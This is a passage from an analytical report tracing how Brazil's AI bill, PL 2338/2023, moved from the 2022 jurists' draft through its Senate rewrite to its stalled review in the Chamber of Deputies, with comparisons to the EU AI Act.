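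The Europeans may not have persuaded anyone, since Brazilian speakers had already asked for explanations, impact assessments and strict liability at the hearings a month earlier. The jurists also did not take all the advice. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, the former German constitutional judge, told them to prohibit biometric surveillance of citizens, but they only set conditions on it. They did, however, hear a good deal of European criticism of the EU text, and their draft is in some ways closer to the critics' views than to the European Commission's.

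### The charge of copying

Pedro Ramos, a lawyer for technology and media companies, argued against the draft soon after the Senate set up its AI committee in August 2023. In RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, he called its model extremely similar to the EU's and said the jurists had given little thought to how it would work in Brazil. He argued that Europe's moves against big technology companies were partly geopolitical, and that Brazil risked becoming a guinea pig for untested rules. Ramos was not a neutral observer, since he also sat on the advisory board of the Brazilian branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body.

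He worried that, in practice, a law full of specific duties and large fines would favour the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply. He thought a list of high-risk uses would soon be out of date and that interest groups could capture a central regulator. He still considered the jurists' text technically sound and the most complete of the four bills before the Senate. He wanted senators to consult more industries, other countries of the global south and the public, article by article, as Brazil had done for the Marco Civil.

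The members had answered the general criticism in advance, writing in the memorandum that the proposal "is not and should not be a legal transplant" of foreign rules, because Brazil has its own political, economic and social circumstances. Several seminar speakers had warned them about such transplants. Jake Effoduh, a scholar of AI in Africa, had told them to start from Brazil's own priorities, strengths and weaknesses. As evidence that they had adapted the draft to Brazil, the members cited its treatment of racism and structural inequality, including the right to have discriminatory bias corrected and the extra attention to vulnerable groups.

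Judging by the text alone, the members have the stronger case on the law's overall design, and Ramos is right about the risk tiers and much of the high-risk chapter. He also complained that data protection had too much influence on the draft. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of copying the AI Act, since many of the differences come from the LGPD. PL 21/2020, whose definitions he preferred, also had European influence. Cueva told the seminar that it too was inspired by the EU proposal.

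Ramos's point about untested rules is harder to answer. Orssich had explained that technical standards would give European companies an easy way to meet the high-risk requirements. The jurists borrowed several of those requirements but not the system meant to produce the standards. A Brazilian company would have to wait for its own regulator to define adequate robustness, for example, and in 2022 nobody knew which body that regulator would be.

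### What the EU did next

The final EU Act is closer to the Brazilian draft in several places. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most kinds of listed high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Brazilian right is wider because it covers systems at any level of risk. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The jurists had asked for an assessment of every high-risk system. The EU also replaced the term "user" with "deployer".

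European academics and campaigners had been asking for these changes since 2021, and Hildebrandt's advice to the jurists shows that the ideas were already in circulation. The changes are therefore not evidence that Brazil influenced Brussels.

The EU moved away from the Brazilian text on bans. It extended the prohibition on social scoring to private companies and added other bans, including ones on emotion recognition at work and in schools and on predicting crimes from a person's profile alone. The Brazilian draft has neither of these two bans and treats individual crime prediction as high-risk.

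The EU left liability out of the AI Act. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and in some cases let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A new product liability directive covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but, unlike Article 27 of the Brazilian draft, does not create a general liability regime for those who use AI.

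The EU's high-risk duties, the part of the Act most like the jurists' draft, are also late. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates in May 2026. The duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European companies would therefore start working under these rules five years after the jurists finished the draft that borrowed them.

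## What has Congress done with the draft?

The Senate rewrote much of the jurists' draft and passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies received the bill in March 2025 and had not voted on it by early December 2026.

The jurists approved their text one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT and delivered it on 6 December 2022. Pacheco introduced it almost unchanged as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, so the bill had no rules written for chatbots or image generators, and some rewriting was inevitable.

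### The Senate's committee

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created the CTIA, a temporary committee of senators, to examine the bills that came out of the jurists' work and any new ones on AI. Carlos Viana chaired it. The rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes of the Liberal Party, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Gomes had been in charge of the Senate's AI bills while the jurists were sitting. According to his June 2024 report, Pacheco had asked for the committee.

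Gomes published a first substitute bill on 24 April 2024 and kept revising it until December. The consumer institute Idec (2024) found relevant advances in the April text but also a series of problems. The committee planned to vote on 9 July but postponed the vote after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay. Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing news outlet, said the attempts to vote failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and because of resistance from the right. It named Google and Meta among the opponents. In September the committee held another hearing, on self-regulation. The five speakers included a lawyer for the CNI and a vice-president of a Washington trade body for technology companies.

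The Senate's log of Pacheco's bill numbers the committee amendments up to 198. Gomes accepted 27 in full and 57 in part, and the committee approved his text on 5 December 2024. Senators filed another 45 amendments for the plenary session, but they withdrew 14 and Gomes recommended rejecting the rest. The full Senate approved the text on 10 December in a symbolic vote, in which individual votes are not counted. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta recorded their opposition.

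In the same vote, senators archived PL 21/2020, the Chamber's bill. Amending it would have given the Chamber the final say. Because the Senate passed its own bill instead, it will have the final say on any changes the deputies make.

### What survived and what changed

The table compares the jurists' draft with the Senate's text.

| Subject | Jurists' draft, 2022 | Senate's text, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
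| Forbidden uses | Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by the state | The same, plus autonomous weapons, prediction of individuals' crimes and tools for making child sexual abuse material | Strengthened |
| High-risk list | 14 uses, which the authority can extend | A list of uses, which regulators can extend if they give reasons | Mostly kept |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every system | Good practice | Weakened |
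| Explanation, contestation, human review | At any level of risk | High-risk systems only | Weakened |
| Liability | Strict for high and excessive risk, presumed fault for the rest | Existing civil and consumer law | Weakened |
| Exemptions | Personal use | Also national defence, research and testing before launch, and data infrastructure | Weakened |
| Supervision | A central authority that the executive chooses | The ANPD coordinates the sector regulators | Less central, more independent |
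| Maximum fine | R$50 million and 2% of revenue in Brazil | The same figures | Kept |
| Generative AI | No separate rules | Definitions and duties | Added |
| Copyright | Exception for data mining, open to companies | Payment for commercial use | Reversed in favour of artists |

The largest change for ordinary people is probably the loss of some rights. The version of 3 December 2024, set out in Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, gives everyone the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, the right to privacy and the right to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Only people affected by a high-risk system can demand an explanation, contest the result or ask for human review. The jurists' 15-day deadline for explanations became a "reasonable" period, which the authority would define. The explanation must also respect trade secrets, a question the jurists had left open.

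These rights now depend on how a system is classified, but Gomes had also made the assessment that classifies it voluntary. He defended this as respect for economic freedom, and rejected four amendments on assessments because he had already loosened the rules considerably. A company could run a high-risk system without ever assessing it. A person the company turned down would then have to argue that the system was high-risk, probably without knowing much about how it worked.

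The Senate also weakened the draft's liability rules. Its text leaves consumer cases to the consumer code and other cases to the civil code, and requires judges to take the system's autonomy and risk into account. Judges must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes proof too difficult. A bank's customer would lose little, since the consumer code already provides for strict liability. A job applicant rejected by a screening program would lose more. Strict liability would have applied automatically under the jurists' draft, but under the Senate's text the applicant would have to persuade a court to apply the civil code's rule on risky activities.

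Gomes's text improves the definitions by replacing "supplier" and "operator" with "developer", "distributor" and "deployer" (*aplicador*). This removes a conflict with the LGPD, which uses "operator" in a different sense.

### Policing and weapons

The new bans look like a gain for civil society, though an exemption limits one of them. The jurists had classified the prediction of individuals' crimes as high-risk, and the Senate's text forbids it. The text also forbids systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, as Vilela noted in the newspaper *Brasília Capital*, but it exempts any system developed and used solely for national defence. Read literally, the ban on autonomous weapons would cover the police and private companies but not the armed forces, who are the most likely buyers.

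Live facial recognition was harder to settle. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other groups, including the anti-facial-recognition campaign Take My Face Out of Your Sights, sent Gomes their proposals in May 2024. By contrast, Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete the clause that listed live biometric identification in public places as an excessive risk, according to a Senado Federal report, and to lift the duties on public bodies wherever those duties could hamper public security or investigations.

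Gomes kept the clause but added exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people, crimes in progress and the arrest of wanted people. The 2022 draft required a separate federal law before police could use the technology, while the Senate wrote the exceptions into the bill itself. The Senate's bill is stricter in name than the 2022 draft, but police could start using the technology sooner.

### Social media

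The jurists left social media feeds off their high-risk list. During 2024 Gomes added AI systems used by internet applications, which would have covered the feeds, and this became one of the last big fights over the text. Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas filed amendments to remove the item. Gomes agreed with them on 3 December, saying that the wording was too generic and that the law must never be used against freedom of expression.

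Senator Rogério Carvalho had proposed a narrower item, on platforms that spread content on a large scale and are likely to attract children. Gomes rejected it, arguing that the text already protected minors by banning tools for making sexual abuse material. This is a weak answer because the ban does not address what a platform recommends to a child.

Until then, senators had only gone back to the jurists' list. Gomes made two more concessions before the committee voted on 5 December. He accepted an amendment by Marcos Rogério that he had rejected two days earlier, under which only a specific law can regulate the use of AI to moderate or recommend content online. He also removed two references to the integrity of information at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported. One of them would have made risks to reliable information and the democratic process a criterion for adding systems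 to the high-risk list. A critic told the outlet that the removal was necessary to get the text through. He thought it might make little difference, since the integrity of information was still among the law's foundations.

The amendment on online content matters more because it probably prevents the authority from adding recommendation systems to the high-risk list, which the jurists' 2022 draft would have allowed. The Senate's text is therefore better for the platforms than the jurists' draft was.

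### Who supervises

Gomes chose decentralised regulation to avoid the bureaucracy that a central agency might create, according to the political news site Congresso em Foco. The text sets up a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), which the ANPD, the data protection authority, coordinates. Existing regulators keep control of their own sectors, and the ANPD regulates an activity directly only where no sector regulator exists.

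This is close to what Camargo had asked the jurists for on industry's behalf. Unlike the jurists' draft, the Senate's text requires the authority to have technical and decision-making autonomy. Gomes refused to give employers' confederations three seats in the SIA because its job was to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interest groups.

### Generative AI and copyright

The Senate's text defines general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, and generative AI as models that produce or significantly alter text, images, audio, video or code. It puts extra duties on those with systemic risk, meaning they could significantly harm fundamental rights. Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed several of these rules, including one that requires developers to provide documentation and instructions that companies further down the supply chain can understand. For example, a bank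 that adapts a general text model to rate borrowers would know more about that model. Three senators wanted to limit the duties to high-risk systems, but Gomes rejected the change.

Artists won the most in Congress. In April 2024 Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies, joined film, publishing, drama and press organisations in a letter asking senators for rules to stop AI from stripping creators, academics and journalists of their rights. Marcos Rogério wanted to remove copyright from the bill because he thought it too complex for a general law on AI. Others proposed cutting or softening the rules. Gomes accepted one of these amendments in full and seven in part, but he kept the copyright rules in the bill.

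Under the Senate's text, developers who use protected works for commercial purposes must pay the rights holders, as the consultancy Brownpipe explained. The text also protects people's images and voices. The jurists' draft instead had a data-mining exception that required no payment.

### Workers, and a verdict from close to the commission

The trade unions' allies were less successful than the artists. Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho wanted to guarantee human review of any automated decision to discipline or dismiss a worker, while Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the guidelines on workers entirely. Gomes rejected both proposals. He kept the guidelines, which only steer public policy, and left the rest of the debate to the executive.

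Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) called this a setback for workers' fundamental rights. The organisation, which the commission member Bruno Bioni co-founded, still supported Gomes's text because it balanced innovation with rights and kept the risk-based approach, but was extremely worried about pressure from powerful industries. The statement, dated 3 December, endorsed the 28 November version, which still had internet applications on the high-risk list.

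### The Chamber takes its time

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Chamber set up a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, followed by a report and a committee vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September. João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, spoke at a hearing on generative AI, copyright and the integrity of information. In late November the committee was still holding seminars around the country, including one in Fortaleza that Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for the deputies in *Informação Técnica*.

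Lobbying resumed over the Senate's version. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) proposed new wording for the risk chapter, partly to stop large groups from avoiding their duties by letting small firms develop high-risk systems and then buying them. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, said the lack of a law left companies uncertain and asked for clear rules that would not hold back innovation.

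The bill came closest to a vote in June 2026. Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed it among the main business of the coming week. Two days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, called off the vote. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* said that Ribeiro's report was not finished. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first. This made sense because senators could restore their own text if they disliked the Chamber's.

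In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI for the campaign. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) confirmed that Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, but he was also campaigning in the elections.

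### The position in December 2026

Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill on 1 October as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. Ribeiro had apparently still not published a report two months later.

Motta announced on 2 December that deputies would spend the three weeks before the 23 December recess on pending bills and important subjects. He named only the budget, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso*. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026), votes were expected on the budget and on regulating big technology companies. The technology bill was a separate one on competition in digital markets, and Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de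 lei dos mercados digitais* reported its approval the next day. Motta's vague announcement left room for the AI bill, but a vote before the recess looked unlikely without a report from Ribeiro.

The executive also seems to have sent its own bill. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported in May that a government bill creating the SIA would go through the Chamber alongside PL 2338/2023. The article wrongly calls the Senate's vote unanimous, so its account needs some caution. But a separate bill would make legal sense, because under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose laws on the organisation of federal agencies.

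The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Article 105 of the Chamber's internal rules archives most bills still pending then, but exempts those that came from the Senate or the executive. PL 2338/2023 would therefore remain pending, but its special committee would be dissolved because temporary committees end with the legislature. The next Chamber would have to decide who takes over Ribeiro's unfinished report.
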